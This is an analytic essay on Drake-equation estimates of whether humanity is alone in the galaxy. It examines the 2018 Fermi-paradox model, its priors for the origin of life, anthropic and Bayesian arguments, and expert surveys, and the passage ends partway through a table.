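One way to test how much of the result comes from fl is to set every other factor to the top of its range, so that 100 suitable stars form each year, each has a suitable planet, life always leads to a detectable civilization, and civilizations last for 10 billion years. These factors multiply to 10¹², which would be about ten civilizations for every star in the galaxy. That is unrealistically high, but with these values only a low fl could make the galaxy empty.

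N is now below 1 only if fl is below 10⁻¹². When fl is that small, it is practically equal to x, so the probability is the share of the bell curve more than 12 orders of magnitude below its center. If the standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, then 12 orders of magnitude is 0.24 standard deviations, and the normal distribution gives a probability of 41%. The paper also reports 41% for its version of this test, which sets the other factors to the most optimistic published estimates.

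The table below uses the same method to show how the results change with a different bell curve. Only the 41% and 52% in the first row come from the paper; the other figures are new calculations. The last column goes back to the paper's ranges for the other six factors.

| Center of the curve (origins per planet) | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Probability that N is below 1, other factors most optimistic | Probability that N is below 1, other factors as in the model |
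|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 41% | 52% |
| 1 | 22 | 29% | 48% |
| 1 | 10 | 12% | 41% |
| 1 | 5 | under 1% | 31% |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 50 | 78% | 84% |
| 10⁵⁰ | 50 | 11% | 22% |

With the other factors at their most optimistic, narrowing the curve from 50 orders of magnitude to 5 removes almost all of the probability that humanity is alone. Five orders of magnitude is still a large uncertainty by ordinary standards, since it allows a one in six chance that life starts on fewer than one suitable planet in 100,000.

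Even with the much narrower curve for the origin of life, the chance that N is below 1 is still 31% if the other factors stay as in the model. Part of that chance comes from those other factors, because intelligence may be uncommon and civilizations may be brief or undetectable. Lumina found that N is below 1 in 10% of runs even if life starts on every suitable planet. A 31% chance is large enough to support the paper's claim that an empty sky should not surprise us, but it does not support the claim that humanity is *probably* alone, since N is more likely to be at least 1.

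The result for the observable universe is more sensitive to the width of the curve. N has to be ten billion times smaller for humanity to be alone there than in the galaxy, and only a very wide curve gives such small values much probability. With a standard deviation of 10, the probability that humanity is alone there drops from 38% to about 10%, and with a standard deviation of 5 it drops below 1%.

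Better astronomy hardly changes these results if the curve is as wide as the paper proposes. Several decades of discovering planets have narrowed the factors that matter least to the answer. Replacing the most optimistic estimate of 100 habitable planets a year with Prantzos's 0.1 makes N a thousand times smaller, but raises the 41% only to 43%.

### Whether the center favors the authors

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord admit that it is "highly unclear" where the bell curve should be centered. They chose one origin of life per planet, which they describe as a high rate that makes their argument harder to support. They add that raising the center by another ten orders of magnitude would have only a minor effect. In the full model, this would lower the 52% to about 45%, which is a small change for a factor of ten billion but enough to change the conclusion from "probably alone" to "probably not".

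The claim that their choice is generous has some merit. A planet that stays habitable for three billion years has about 10¹⁷ seconds in which life could start. The model's bell curve gives a 37% probability to values of x above 10¹⁷, at which life would start more than once a second on the average suitable planet. Sandberg has acknowledged that the curve includes worlds where life appears in any puddle left alone for a few minutes, and he doubts that anybody believes in them. Cutting off the curve at 10¹⁷ and leaving the lower side unchanged raises the 41% in the optimistic test to 64%.

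The other version of fl also gives a higher figure. It uses separate log-uniform ranges for the three components of x. In Lumina's account, these are 10 million to 10 billion years for the time, 100 to 10¹⁵ cubic meters for the volume, and 10⁻¹⁸⁸ to 10¹⁵ origins per cubic meter per year for the rate. The middle of the combined range is near 10⁻⁷⁰ origins per planet, and Lumina's reconstruction gives an 84% probability that N is below 1. The middle is that low mainly because the range for the rate goes down to 10⁻¹⁸⁸, so the answer depends on the choice of lower limit, as it does with the log-uniform priors on the frequency of civilizations.

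The defense of the curve's center does not justify its width, however. Once x is above about 10, life starts on practically every suitable planet, so most of the upper half of the curve gives almost the same fl, and even an x of 10⁵⁰ cannot make fl larger than 1. But fl keeps shrinking as x falls. Widening the curve equally in both directions therefore always makes an empty galaxy more probable, although it looks even-handed. Cutting the curve off at 10¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁷ reduces the 41% to 14%. The paper's defense will satisfy someone who finds the fastest rates incredible but has no similar objection to the slowest, but not someone who thinks both extremes are equally fanciful.

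Lumina's own objection is that the range is implausibly large even when the curve is only 22 orders of magnitude wide. Such a curve puts almost all of the probability on life starting either nearly everywhere or nearly nowhere. Lumina also tried two milder assumptions. If life appears on exactly 16% of suitable planets, 17% of runs give N below 1. If fl varies between 0 and 1 with an average of about 9%, 23% of runs do.

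Those alternatives have the opposite fault of being too confident. The second gives a probability of only about 1 in 100,000 to an fl below one in a million, and no one has evidence to justify that. They are useful for comparison, but they do not show that 17% or 23% is closer to the truth than 52%.

A single discovery could change the result so much because the prior puts most of its probability near two extremes. Lumina calculated that if a probe found life on Saturn's moon Titan that had started there independently, the probability that N is below 1 would fall from 48% to 6.6% in the first version of the model and from 84% to 6.6% in the second. The calculation also raises the number of habitable worlds per star, since moons would now count, but most of the fall comes from fl. Microbes on Titan would practically rule out the extreme in which life starts nearly nowhere, leaving the one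 in which it starts nearly everywhere. The 36-point gap between the two versions would close because both put so little probability between those extremes.

### Factors that rise and fall together

The computer draws each factor independently, so a run with a tiny fl is no more likely than any other to have a tiny fi. This assumes that the factors are unrelated in nature, and also that learning about one should not change our estimates of the others. But if scientists learned that life starts easily, they might reasonably become more optimistic about intelligence too.

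Such links can matter. Suppose the chances in the nine-factor galaxy are all equal, and only their common value is unknown, somewhere between 0 and 0.2. The expected number of civilizations rises from 100 to about 5,100, because high values now occur together. The probability of an empty galaxy also rises, from 21% to 28%, because low values occur together too.

Verendel and Häggström examined the related question of whether discovering alien life would be bad news for humanity. They considered three steps: the appearance of simple life, its development into a civilization like ours, and that civilization's growth into one visible across the universe. Astronomers have seen no civilizations that completed the third step, so at least one step must be hard. If simple life turned out to be common, the hard step would more likely be one of the other two, and it might still be ahead of us.

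They tested this reasoning with three priors. With independent uniform priors on the three probabilities, finding simple life on another planet lowers the expected chance that a civilization like ours passes the last step. Independent log-uniform priors with a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ give the same result. The third prior is also log-uniform but makes all three probabilities equal, because a universe may favor complexity at every level or at none. Under this prior, the same discovery is good news because it raises the estimate for all three steps.

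The two authors consider perfect correlation too extreme to be a very good choice, but their appendix shows that the result still holds if a small part of the prior allows the three probabilities to differ. They conclude that the argument needs some assumption about how the steps are related, and that our failure to detect other civilizations does not provide one.

In the 2018 model as published, correlation between the factors can have little effect on the probability of being alone, because the other six factors together have a standard deviation of less than three orders of magnitude, compared with 50 for x. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord discuss Verendel and Häggström's work and consider two ways in which the factors might be linked, through life spreading between planets and through gamma-ray bursts that sterilize whole regions. They find that both effects are modest.

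Independence would matter more if fi were as uncertain as Sandberg thinks it could be. If intelligence had the same bell curve as the origin of life, with the same limit of 1, and every other input stayed at its most optimistic value, the probability that N is below 1 would depend on how the two are related. If they are independent, it rises from 41% to about 65%, because either step could be nearly impossible. If they rise and fall together, it is only about 45%. Whether humanity is "probably" alone would then depend much more on whether the kind of universe that makes life easy also makes intelligence easy, and hardly on whether intelligence is rare.

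### Published guesses as a measure of uncertainty

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord also ran the calculation with estimates from the scientific literature instead of their own ranges, picking one at random for each factor in every run. N was below 1 in 30% of runs and below 10⁻¹⁰ in 10%, with a median of about a hundred civilizations. They regard this as a cautious test because people who doubt that aliens exist seldom write papers estimating how many there are. The published estimates are therefore probably skewed high, yet they still leave a substantial chance that the galaxy is empty.

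Published estimates of N vary widely. Prantzos lists 1960s estimates of two million by Cameron and one million by Sagan, as well as estimates below 100 by von Hoerner in 1962 and Jones in 1981. He adds that early estimates were higher on average than later ones, but he calls the exercise "rather meaningless" because for most of that time astronomers could measure only the rate at which stars form.

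If Prantzos is right, the range of published values is a poor measure of how uncertain anyone should be. The range can be narrow because scientists copied a convenient value of 0.1 from one another, or wide because one author included an extreme value for illustration. Collecting more opinions doesn't add data. Wright says that theoretical work on the Drake equation starts from "extreme ignorance", with a sample of one.

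Mixing the estimates can also produce great uncertainty about a number on which researchers agree. Two biologists might agree, for example, that one suitable planet in a million develops intelligence. One thinks that life is easy and intelligence rare, and so sets fl to 1 and fi to one in a million. The other thinks the reverse. Random picking combines the two high values in a quarter of runs, which makes intelligence certain on every suitable planet. In another quarter it combines the two low values and gets one in a trillion, and neither biologist believes either result.

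Sandberg defends the mixing because it breaks up habits of thought. Some authors tend to choose factors that yield about one civilization per galaxy, and others choose factors that make N about equal to L in years. Separating the factors keeps the result from depending on either habit. This is reasonable if authors adjusted their numbers to reach a total they liked, but it loses information if they had good reasons for pairing a high value with a low one. The published numbers alone are not enough to tell which they did.

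Given the 30% figure, someone who takes the published estimates at face value and treats the factors as independent should not be confident that the galaxy has other civilizations. That figure adds little support to the 52%, which comes from a different assumption about fl.

### What astrobiologists think

Asking scientists directly for their opinion at least avoids assembling beliefs that nobody holds. In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues asked researchers between February and June 2024 whether they agreed with three statements. The first was that life of at least a basic kind is likely to exist elsewhere in the universe. The second was about organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria, and the third was about organisms with cognitive abilities comparable or superior to those of humans.

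| Statement: it is likely that this exists elsewhere in the universe | Group | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic life | Astrobiologists | 86.6% |
| Basic life | Other scientists | 88.4% |
| Complex life | Astrobiologists | 67.4% |
| Intelligent life | Astrobiologists | 58.2% |

For the first statement, 521 of 1,176 astrobiologists and 534 of 1,397 other scientists replied. About 37% of the astrobiologists contacted responded to the second statement and 38% to the third. Less than 2% of astrobiologists disagreed that basic life is likely, and about 12% were neutral. For intelligent life, 10.2% disagreed that it is likely, and almost a third were neutral. Some participants told the team informally that they chose "neutral" because they were less confident, and others said they did not want to speculate.

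Other scientists agreed with the first statement as often as astrobiologists did, although more of them strongly disagreed (2.4% against 0.4%). The team made this comparison to test the common suspicion that astrobiologists are optimists because pessimists choose another field. They also found no significant difference between physicists and biologists, although physicists are often suspected of being more hopeful because the size of the universe impresses them, while biologists know how complicated life is. More than half of the people contacted did not reply, and the team could not rule out that those with strong opinions about aliens were more willing to.

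The survey's 58.2% in favor of intelligent life is compatible with a model in which humanity is probably alone in the galaxy. The survey asked about the universe, which may be infinite, and one other intelligent species anywhere in it would make the third statement true. Someone can agree with that statement and still be nearly certain that the Milky Way has no other civilization. Sandberg's own view is close to this.

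The survey percentages also measure how many astrobiologists agree that extraterrestrial life is likely, rather than how probable they think it is. If every astrobiologist put the probability of intelligent life elsewhere at 60%, all of them could agree that it is likely, and the survey would then report 100%. The 2018 model gives a 62% probability of intelligent life elsewhere in the observable universe. If the observable universe has about 10²² potentially habitable planets, as Verendel and Häggström suggest it may, the model's bell curve gives about a 67% probability that at least one other planet has basic life. A respondent who believed the model completely could therefore have agreed with all three statements.

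Agreement fell by 19 percentage points between basic and complex life, and by 9 between complex and intelligent life. Astrobiologists apparently consider the step from something like a bacterium to a larger organism a bigger obstacle than the step from there to intelligence. In the 2018 model, both steps are part of fi, which has a range of only three orders of magnitude, while the origin of life has by far the widest range. If the respondents are right to worry about complex life, fi may need a wider range, which would make the model predict an emptier galaxy, even though most respondents are optimistic about life in general.

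Whether the survey counts as evidence depends on what the respondents know. Durham University's *Do aliens exist*, a popular account by the survey team, described a solid consensus that basic life exists elsewhere. In their paper, Vickers and colleagues more cautiously expressed at least moderate confidence in that claim. They used a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, which rates confidence by both expert agreement and strength of evidence. Strong agreement does not justify high confidence when the evidence is weak.

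An anonymous reviewer objected that even moderate confidence was too much because there is effectively no evidence. The team replied that the reviewer was counting only direct evidence. They had asked four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology in Edinburgh to rate the evidence for the first statement, including indirect evidence, and after about 20 minutes the panel agreed on seven out of ten. One of the survey's authors works at the same center, and the team called the exercise informal. The panel's score is also expert opinion, so it cannot show that the survey's opinions have a firmer basis. The panel considered only whether basic life exists anywhere in the universe, and was not asked to rate the evidence about intelligence or about this galaxy.

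## Earth as the only example

Earth is the only planet on which anyone has found life, let alone intelligence. Estimates of how often life leads to a civilization therefore rely on Earth's history. Some people treat that history as typical and calculate that the galaxy has dozens or hundreds of civilizations, while others treat it as a series of lucky events and conclude that we are probably alone.

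### Two readings of one planet

Westby and Conselice (2020), in *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Intelligent Life*, assume that every sufficiently Earth-like planet produces a civilization in about the time Earth took. The rest of their calculation needs only astronomical data and a lifetime for civilizations. They estimate that 1.5% of the galaxy's 250 billion stars are between 4.5 and 5.5 billion years old. About half of those have at least the sun's share of heavy elements, and 19% of that half have a rocky planet at a distance where water could be liquid. This leaves about 355 million planets. If each has a civilization for 100 years at some point in a billion-year window, one in ten million has one now, which gives 36 civilizations in the galaxy.

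That is the strictest case. If civilizations can arise at any time after a star reaches 5 billion years of age, and around stars with as little as a tenth of the sun's share of heavy elements, the estimate is 928 civilizations.

The estimate of 36 civilizations has an error range of 4 to 211, which covers only the astronomical inputs. Westby and Conselice call 36 a lower limit because civilizations may last longer than 100 years. They also describe their results as upper limits because they assume that every suitable planet produces a civilization that uses radio. The figure is therefore neither a firm minimum nor a firm maximum. If only one suitable planet in a thousand produces such a civilization, the estimate falls to 0.036.

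The astrophysicist John Gribbin reaches the opposite conclusion in Scientific American's *Are Humans Alone in the Milky Way?* (2018), arguing that life almost certainly exists elsewhere in the galaxy but that another technological civilization almost certainly does not. He bases this on a long chain of coincidences behind our existence. The sun formed late enough to have rocky planets, in a part of the galaxy far from most exploding stars. A collision with a Mars-sized body gave the young Earth a large moon, a thin crust and a strong magnetic field. About two billion years after life began, one simple cell engulfed another without digesting it, and all animals and plants descend from that merger. Much later, the human population may have shrunk to about a thousand.

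Gribbin never calculates a combined probability for these coincidences. He places fewer than 5% of the galaxy's stars in the habitable region, but gives no probability for the later events. Five percent of 250 billion is 12.5 billion stars, so the later events would need a combined probability below about 1 in 12 billion to bring the expected number of civilizations under one. The probability may well be that low, but Gribbin doesn't show that it is. He also treats Earth as typical when he takes the early start of life as a sign that life is common, but as exceptional when he attributes the later steps to luck.

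The two conclusions differ less than they seem to if "alone" means having nobody to talk to. American Scientist's *Alone in the Universe* (2011) counts humanity as effectively alone if there is no other civilization within 1,250 light-years, a region of about 30 million stars. A message and its reply would take 100 human generations to travel that distance. Neighboring civilizations are about 17,000 light-years apart in Westby and Conselice's strictest case and about 3,320 light-years apart in their case with 928 civilizations, so we could easily be effectively alone in either case.

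### When one planet can stand for many

The estimate of 36 civilizations relies on the principle of mediocrity, also known as the Copernican principle, which holds that we should assume our situation is ordinary unless we have evidence otherwise. In *Big Numbers and Induction in the Case for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1993), the philosopher Roy Mash examined how people combine this principle with the huge number of planets. He found that people arguing for alien intelligence nearly always appeal openly to big numbers, and often generalize from a single case without saying so.

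A large number of planets does not by itself make other civilizations likely, because the expected number of civilizations also depends on the chance that one arises on a given planet. Astronomers know the number of rocky planets in the observable universe to within about a factor of ten, but Lacki calls this knowledge useless as long as that chance might be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, compares the situation to a lottery in which someone with a hundred billion tickets should still expect to lose, because the winning number can be anything from one to 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

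The principle of mediocrity is supposed to supply the missing probability. If you draw one marble from a bag of unknown contents and it is red, you have some reason to think that many of the others are red. In this analogy, Earth is the marble and intelligent life is its color. Cowie, who defends Mash's skepticism, gives two reasons why the argument fails. First, it would work equally well for any other property of Earth, such as having shoelaces, so we should expect to find shoelaces all over the galaxy too. Second, we did not pick Earth at random. It is as if every marble turned red when you touched it, so drawing a red one would give you no reason to think the others were red.

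Since Mash wrote, astronomers have found that the galaxy has billions of planets at suitable distances from their stars, that liquid water exists on moons in our own solar system, and that the chemical elements of life are widespread. Cowie replies that these conditions are necessary for life, but equally necessary for spaghetti bolognese, so meeting them does not show that life is likely. To estimate how likely it is, scientists would need either a sample of other planets on which they could count the inhabited ones or an account of how chemistry turns into life, and they have neither.

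Even if Earth were not a biased sample, we would have to decide whether to treat it as an example of a planet, a rocky planet, a rocky planet with both oceans and continents, or a planet with observers. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, point out that Earth is unusual among planets in general, while calling it typical of planets that resemble it is a tautology. Choosing the class of intelligent species does not help either, because that class may have only one member, in which case we would be typical of it whatever the galaxy is like.

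The principle of mediocrity doesn't specify which features of Earth to treat as typical, and estimates of the number of civilizations depend on that choice. Westby and Conselice estimate 36 civilizations by treating Earth as typical in how long intelligence took to develop. But by their own figures, the solar system is unusual in two other ways. The average star in the galaxy is 9.8 billion years old, more than twice the age of the sun, and about three-quarters of their suitable planets orbit M dwarfs, small dim stars that may be too unstable for life. If Earth is also typical in the kind of star it orbits, M dwarfs should not count, and the estimate falls to about 10. Relaxing the timing requirement instead, and accepting stars with fewer heavy elements, gives 928.

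### One route and all the routes

Gribbin's argument has a different weakness. Each of his events may have been improbable, but the number of civilizations depends on the chance of reaching intelligence by any route. Similarly, every shuffle of a pack of cards produces an order that had a probability of roughly 1 in 10⁶⁸.

Suppose a planet's history has ten turning points, each with a hundred equally likely outcomes, and that the galaxy has 100 billion suitable planets. Any exact history then has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so Earth's is very unlikely to be repeated on any of them. The chance that intelligence evolves elsewhere depends on how many of the outcomes at each turning point still allow it.

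| Outcomes per turn that would do | Chance of intelligence per planet | Expected number of planets with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in a billion |
| 5 in 100 | about 10⁻¹³ | 0.01 |
| 50 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 100 million |

A historian on any of the successful planets would find ten turning points, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of going exactly as it did. The history would look equally lucky in all three galaxies. To tell the galaxies apart, the historian would have to know what would have happened if a turning point had gone differently.

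Some items on Gribbin's list limit every route to intelligence, at least on rocky planets. Such planets can't form without heavy elements, for example, though about half the stars in the galaxy meet even the strictest requirement that Westby and Conselice set. The near-extinction of our ancestors is a much weaker item, because if they had died out, some other species might have built radio telescopes ten or a hundred million years later. Gribbin also traces Earth's thin crust, magnetic field, moving continents and stable axial tilt to the single impact that made the moon, so multiplying separate probabilities for each of these would count that impact several times.

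The merger that produced complex cells looks like a better candidate for a rare and necessary step, since all animals and plants descend from a single merger. But Gribbin himself allows that there may have been other mergers whose descendants were eaten, so a single surviving line doesn't show that it happened only once.

People on the other side of the argument point to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. This is good evidence that features that evolved many times can be reached by several routes. Technological intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, but that doesn't show it is hard to reach, because the first species on any planet to ask how hard it is will find no predecessors, even if a dozen others would have evolved it later.

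### Carter's selection argument

*The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983) uses an example about a trap to introduce a selection effect that operates on observers themselves. Grain is disappearing from a barn, and mice and rats are equally plausible culprits. Catching a mouse in a trap is evidence that mice are responsible only if the trap could also have caught a rat. If the trap was too small for a rat, the first animal in it would almost certainly have been a mouse, whichever species was taking the grain.

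Let "easy" be the hypothesis that life commonly develops on habitable planets and "hard" the hypothesis that it very rarely does. The evidence is that our own planet has life, so the Bayes factor is

P(our planet has life, if easy) / P(our planet has life, if hard)

The existence of life on Earth does not change the odds that life starts easily, because the first planet any observers examine is their own, and it must have life or they would not be there. The probability that they find life on it is 1 whether abiogenesis is easy or hard, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Someone who gave easy abiogenesis a credence of 10% before considering Earth should still give it 10% afterwards. Finding life on a habitable planet picked at random would be strong evidence. If life starts on nine in ten such planets under the easy hypothesis and on one in a million under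 the hard one, the Bayes factor would be 900,000.

The argument does not show that life is rare, and it does not apply to every discovery about life. David Spiegel and Edwin Turner point out in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) that we had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but not on one where life began twice, or in a galaxy with life on a second planet. Evidence of a second, independent origin would therefore bear on how common life is. Gribbin writes that life did emerge twice on Earth, once as bacteria and once as archaea, another group of simple cells, which would be such evidence if he were right. However, Cowie notes that the chemistry of all known life strongly suggests a single source.

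### Whitmire's objection

The mathematician Daniel Whitmire thinks that Carter's reasoning would make all known facts worthless as evidence. In *Abiogenesis* (2022), he gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides, and that lands heads three times in a row. Before the tosses, three heads had a probability of 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one, so the probability that the coin is fair drops from 1/2 to 1/9. If the three heads were instead given a probability of 1 under both hypotheses because they have already happened, the probability that the coin is fair would stay at 1/2, which is clearly wrong.

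Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. It troubles Bayesians because scientists often test theories against facts they already know. For example, physicists counted the drift in Mercury's orbit in favor of Einstein's theory, though astronomers had measured it long before. Whitmire follows the philosopher Clark Glymour's recommendation to calculate the likelihoods as if the evidence were not yet known. Before life began, Earth was one lifeless planet among many. Life was more likely to start there if abiogenesis is easy, so the fact that it did is evidence that abiogenesis is easy.

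To estimate how strong that evidence is, Whitmire compares two timescales. How long life takes to begin depends on chemistry, while how long a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, so there is no reason for the two to be similar. To illustrate how rarely unrelated timescales match, only 38 of about 3,000 kinds of radioactive nuclei have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. Life should therefore usually take either far less time to begin than a planet stays habitable or far more.

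Whitmire first concluded that easy abiogenesis is nearly certain, but that calculation treated the two timescale hypotheses as prior probabilities when they should have supplied the likelihoods. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) corrects the error. The new calculation assumes that life starts on nearly every Earth-like planet if abiogenesis is easy and on fewer than one in ten if it is hard. This gives a Bayes factor above 10 and, starting from even odds, a probability of at least about 91% for easy abiogenesis. The factor of 10 is a minimum. If "hard" means one planet in 10²⁰, the same method gives a factor of 10²⁰.

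Carter's paper already contains much of an answer. He distinguished the probability that a theory gives to an event from the probability of observing that event with the method used. The likelihoods in his argument are 1 because of how we came to observe Earth, not because the evidence is old. Someone watching the coin could have seen tails, and astronomers could have measured a different orbit for Mercury, but nobody could have observed that their own home planet had no life.

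Balbi and Lingam describe a case that is closer to ours. You are asleep while somebody draws red and white balls from an urn, and they wake you only when a white one comes up. You then know that the urn had at least one white ball, but not whether white balls are common. Similarly, if somebody keeps tossing Whitmire's coin and wakes you after the first run of three heads, a fair coin will also produce that run, after 14 tosses on average. You would then have no reason to suspect a two-headed coin, as long as you could not tell how long you had slept.

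Whitmire also offers an analogy with his own conception. If his parents had an 85% chance of conceiving in a given year without contraception and a 1% chance with it, and were equally likely to have used it or not, then his existence makes it 99% likely that they did not. This seems right because the world contains both kinds of couple. Most children come from couples who conceive easily, so a child is right to expect to have such parents. Easy and hard abiogenesis, however, are rival hypotheses about all planets. If conception were hard for everyone, there would be fewer children, but each would still find that their parents had conceived.

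In another example, Whitmire observes that our existence is evidence against an asteroid having destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. This is correct, but such an impact would have made our existence impossible, whereas we could exist even if abiogenesis is hard, provided that there are enough planets for it to happen somewhere. Whitmire's reasoning does work against the hypothesis that life is so rare that even the whole universe would probably have none, unless we follow Carter in taking our existence as given.

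### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers have proposed two general rules for reasoning from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random member of all the actual observers in our reference class. The self-indication assumption adds that our existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Suppose the galaxy has either one civilization or 1,000, with even odds. In both cases every observer finds life at home, so under self-sampling the odds stay even, as Carter says. Under self-indication, 1,000 civilizations become 1,000 times as likely as one. Whitmire's likelihoods have the same effect, because if life is 1,000 times as likely to arise on one particular planet, we should also expect 1,000 times as many inhabited planets. He mentions self-indication as possible further support for easy abiogenesis, but using both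 would count the same evidence twice. He also calls the rule controversial, and *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds several of the arguments for it flawed or inconclusive.

Self-indication would settle the question for this galaxy almost by itself, using no observation except that we exist. The mean N in the 2018 model is 27 million. If each run is weighted by its N, the runs with N below 1 fall from 52% of the total to less than one part in 50 million. The same rule would favor a theory by a trillion to one if it predicted a trillion times as many observers as its rival, which is a good reason to distrust the rule.

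Balbi and Lingam take a position between the two extremes. They treat the appearance of life on at least one of the galaxy's habitable planets as evidence. If each of n such planets has a chance p of developing life, the likelihood of this evidence is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a log-uniform prior that stops at 10⁻¹⁵ and ten habitable planets, they are 95% confident that p is above 1.5%. With ten million habitable planets, the bound drops to about 1 in 10 million, because one success among so many is easier to explain by luck. With a prior uniform in 1/p, the bound stays within a few multiples of 10⁻¹⁵ in both cases. A larger number of habitable planets, which optimists cite in their favor, makes life on Earth weaker evidence that life arises easily.

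How much we can infer from our existence therefore depends on the size of the region in which a civilization had to appear. The earlier log-uniform prior on f, the fraction of stars with a civilization, has a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and makes an empty galaxy 89% probable. The table shows how that probability changes under different descriptions of our existence.

| What we take ourselves to have learned | Probability that f is below 10⁻¹¹ |
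|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% |
| A star picked at random has a civilization | 1 in 100 billion |
| At least one star in the galaxy has a civilization | 3% |
| At least one star in the observable universe has a civilization | 51% |
| At least one star in an infinite universe has a civilization | 89% |

The second row corresponds to Whitmire's view and the last to Carter's. The probability ranges from practically zero to 89%, even though nobody in this dispute disagrees about any fact of astronomy or biology.

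### What counting humanity does to the 2018 model

Baak and Snoek apply this kind of reasoning to the model in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox". They start from a threshold that Adam Frank and Woodruff Sullivan calculated in 2016. If the chance that a habitable planet ever develops a technological species is below about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴, humanity is probably the only such species that has ever existed in the observable universe. At that value, rerunning the history of the universe 100 times would produce a technological species only once. The threshold is not evidence that the actual chance is any larger.

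Baak and Snoek turn the threshold into a lower limit by counting humanity as an observation. They also count only species transmitting now, rather than all that have ever existed. If the expected number of such species in the observable universe is n, the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. This probability is below 5% when n is below 0.051, so they exclude those values at 95% confidence. The galaxy has far fewer stars, so the corresponding lower limit on N is 8 × 10⁻¹³.

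They then discard the runs of the model that fall below the limit, about a quarter of the total. The probability that N is below 1 in the galaxy drops from 48% to 32%, and the corresponding probability for the observable universe drops from 26% to 2.4%. The galaxy's probability falls less because a very low N is compatible with our existence. For example, an N of 10⁻⁹ still means about 67 civilizations in the observable universe, and one of them could be ours.

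Discarding runs is a crude way to use the evidence. It removes a run with n = 0.05 but leaves full weight on one with n = 0.06, which gives humanity only a 6% chance of existing. The result also depends on the choice of a 95% confidence limit. At 99%, the figure for the observable universe would be 3.7%. Bayes' rule needs no cutoff because it multiplies each run's weight by its likelihood, 1 − e⁻ⁿ.

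Baak and Snoek's starting figures are also lower than the original 52% and 38%. The difference in units that explains Lumina's results is a more likely cause than the one they give, an unusually flat tail in the original distribution. Recalculating with a spread of 22 orders of magnitude for the origin of life, instead of 50, reproduces all four of their figures, before and after the cut.

The next table compares the two spreads and the two ways of using the evidence. The first two results in the top two rows are Baak and Snoek's. The rest are new calculations, including the 39%, which is 38% in the 2018 paper.

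| Treatment of humanity's existence | Alone in galaxy (spread 22) | Alone in observable universe (spread 22) | Alone in galaxy (spread 50) | Alone in observable universe (spread 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 48% | 26% | 52% | 39% |
| Runs below the limit discarded | 32% | 2.4% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Every run weighted by its likelihood | 31% | 0.7% | 22% | 0.4% |

Both corrections strengthen Baak and Snoek's conclusion. With the spread intended in the 2018 paper and the weights that Bayes' rule requires, counting humanity as evidence lowers the probability that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to 22%. The model would then imply that we are probably not alone, before accounting for the failure to find aliens.

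However, the 22% depends on counting only the stars in the observable universe. Baak and Snoek chose that region because it includes all the stars available to us, but its edge limits only what we can see, and life could just as well have started beyond it. If the whole universe has 10²⁰ times as many stars, the 22% becomes 37%, and if it is infinite, the figure returns to 52%. Someone who follows Whitmire and asks how likely life was to start on Earth in particular would instead weight each run by fl and get about 10%. Baak and Snoek present their work as an application of Whitmire's argument, but their likelihood is much closer to Balbi and Lingam's.

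The same ambiguity affects Baak and Snoek's estimate of the chance that other civilizations exist. If the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is 1, they put the chance of at least one besides ours at 42%. That is correct if we know only that the universe contains at least one. If we know instead that Earth in particular has one, the chances for every other planet are unchanged, and the probability of at least one other civilization is 63%.

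Counting humanity as evidence also requires a prior that does not already include it. Baak and Snoek say in a footnote that they read the 2018 ranges this way, as beliefs from before humanity developed. But Sandberg, Drexler and Ord knew that life had started on at least one planet when they centered their curve on one origin of life per planet. If knowing this led them to choose a higher value, the 52% already reflects some of the evidence, and weighting the runs by that evidence again would push the probability too low.

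## What the timing of life on Earth adds

Observers will always find life on their own planet, but not necessarily life that began early. Earth has had oceans for about 4.4 billion years and life for at least 3.5 billion. Technological intelligence appeared only recently, perhaps a billion years before the brightening sun makes Earth uninhabitable for complex life. People who think there are other intelligent species in the galaxy cite life's early start, while people who think we are alone cite the late arrival of intelligence.

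### The early start under three priors

In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, David Spiegel and Edwin Turner assume that life starts at a constant average rate, r times per billion years, on any planet like the young Earth. The probability that it starts within t billion years is then 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ.

Their model also allows for the time that observers need to evolve. If evolution takes at least a billion years to get from the first cells to somebody who wonders about them, then life on a planet as old as ours, 4.5 billion years, had to start within the first 3.5 billion. Everyone who asks the question on such a planet will find that it did. The likelihood is therefore the share of these planets on which life started as early as it did here. In the paper's optimistic case, Earth became habitable 0.5 billion years after it formed and had life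 by 0.7 billion, which gives

likelihood = (1 − e^(−0.2r)) / (1 − e^(−3r))

If r is large, life starts almost at once everywhere and the likelihood is 1. If r is tiny, life starts at most once on a planet and is equally likely to start at any point in the 3 billion years, so the likelihood is 0.2/3, or 1/15. It stays at 1/15 however small r becomes. The early start can therefore favor a high rate over a low one by at most 15 to 1, and it cannot distinguish a low rate from one so low that life almost never starts.

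Spiegel and Turner combined this likelihood with three priors, each running up to 1,000 origins per billion years. For each prior, the table shows the probability that r is below one origin per billion years. These figures were newly calculated from the paper's formula, and the one for the log-uniform prior is 9%, compared with about 12% in the paper.

| Prior | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
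|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
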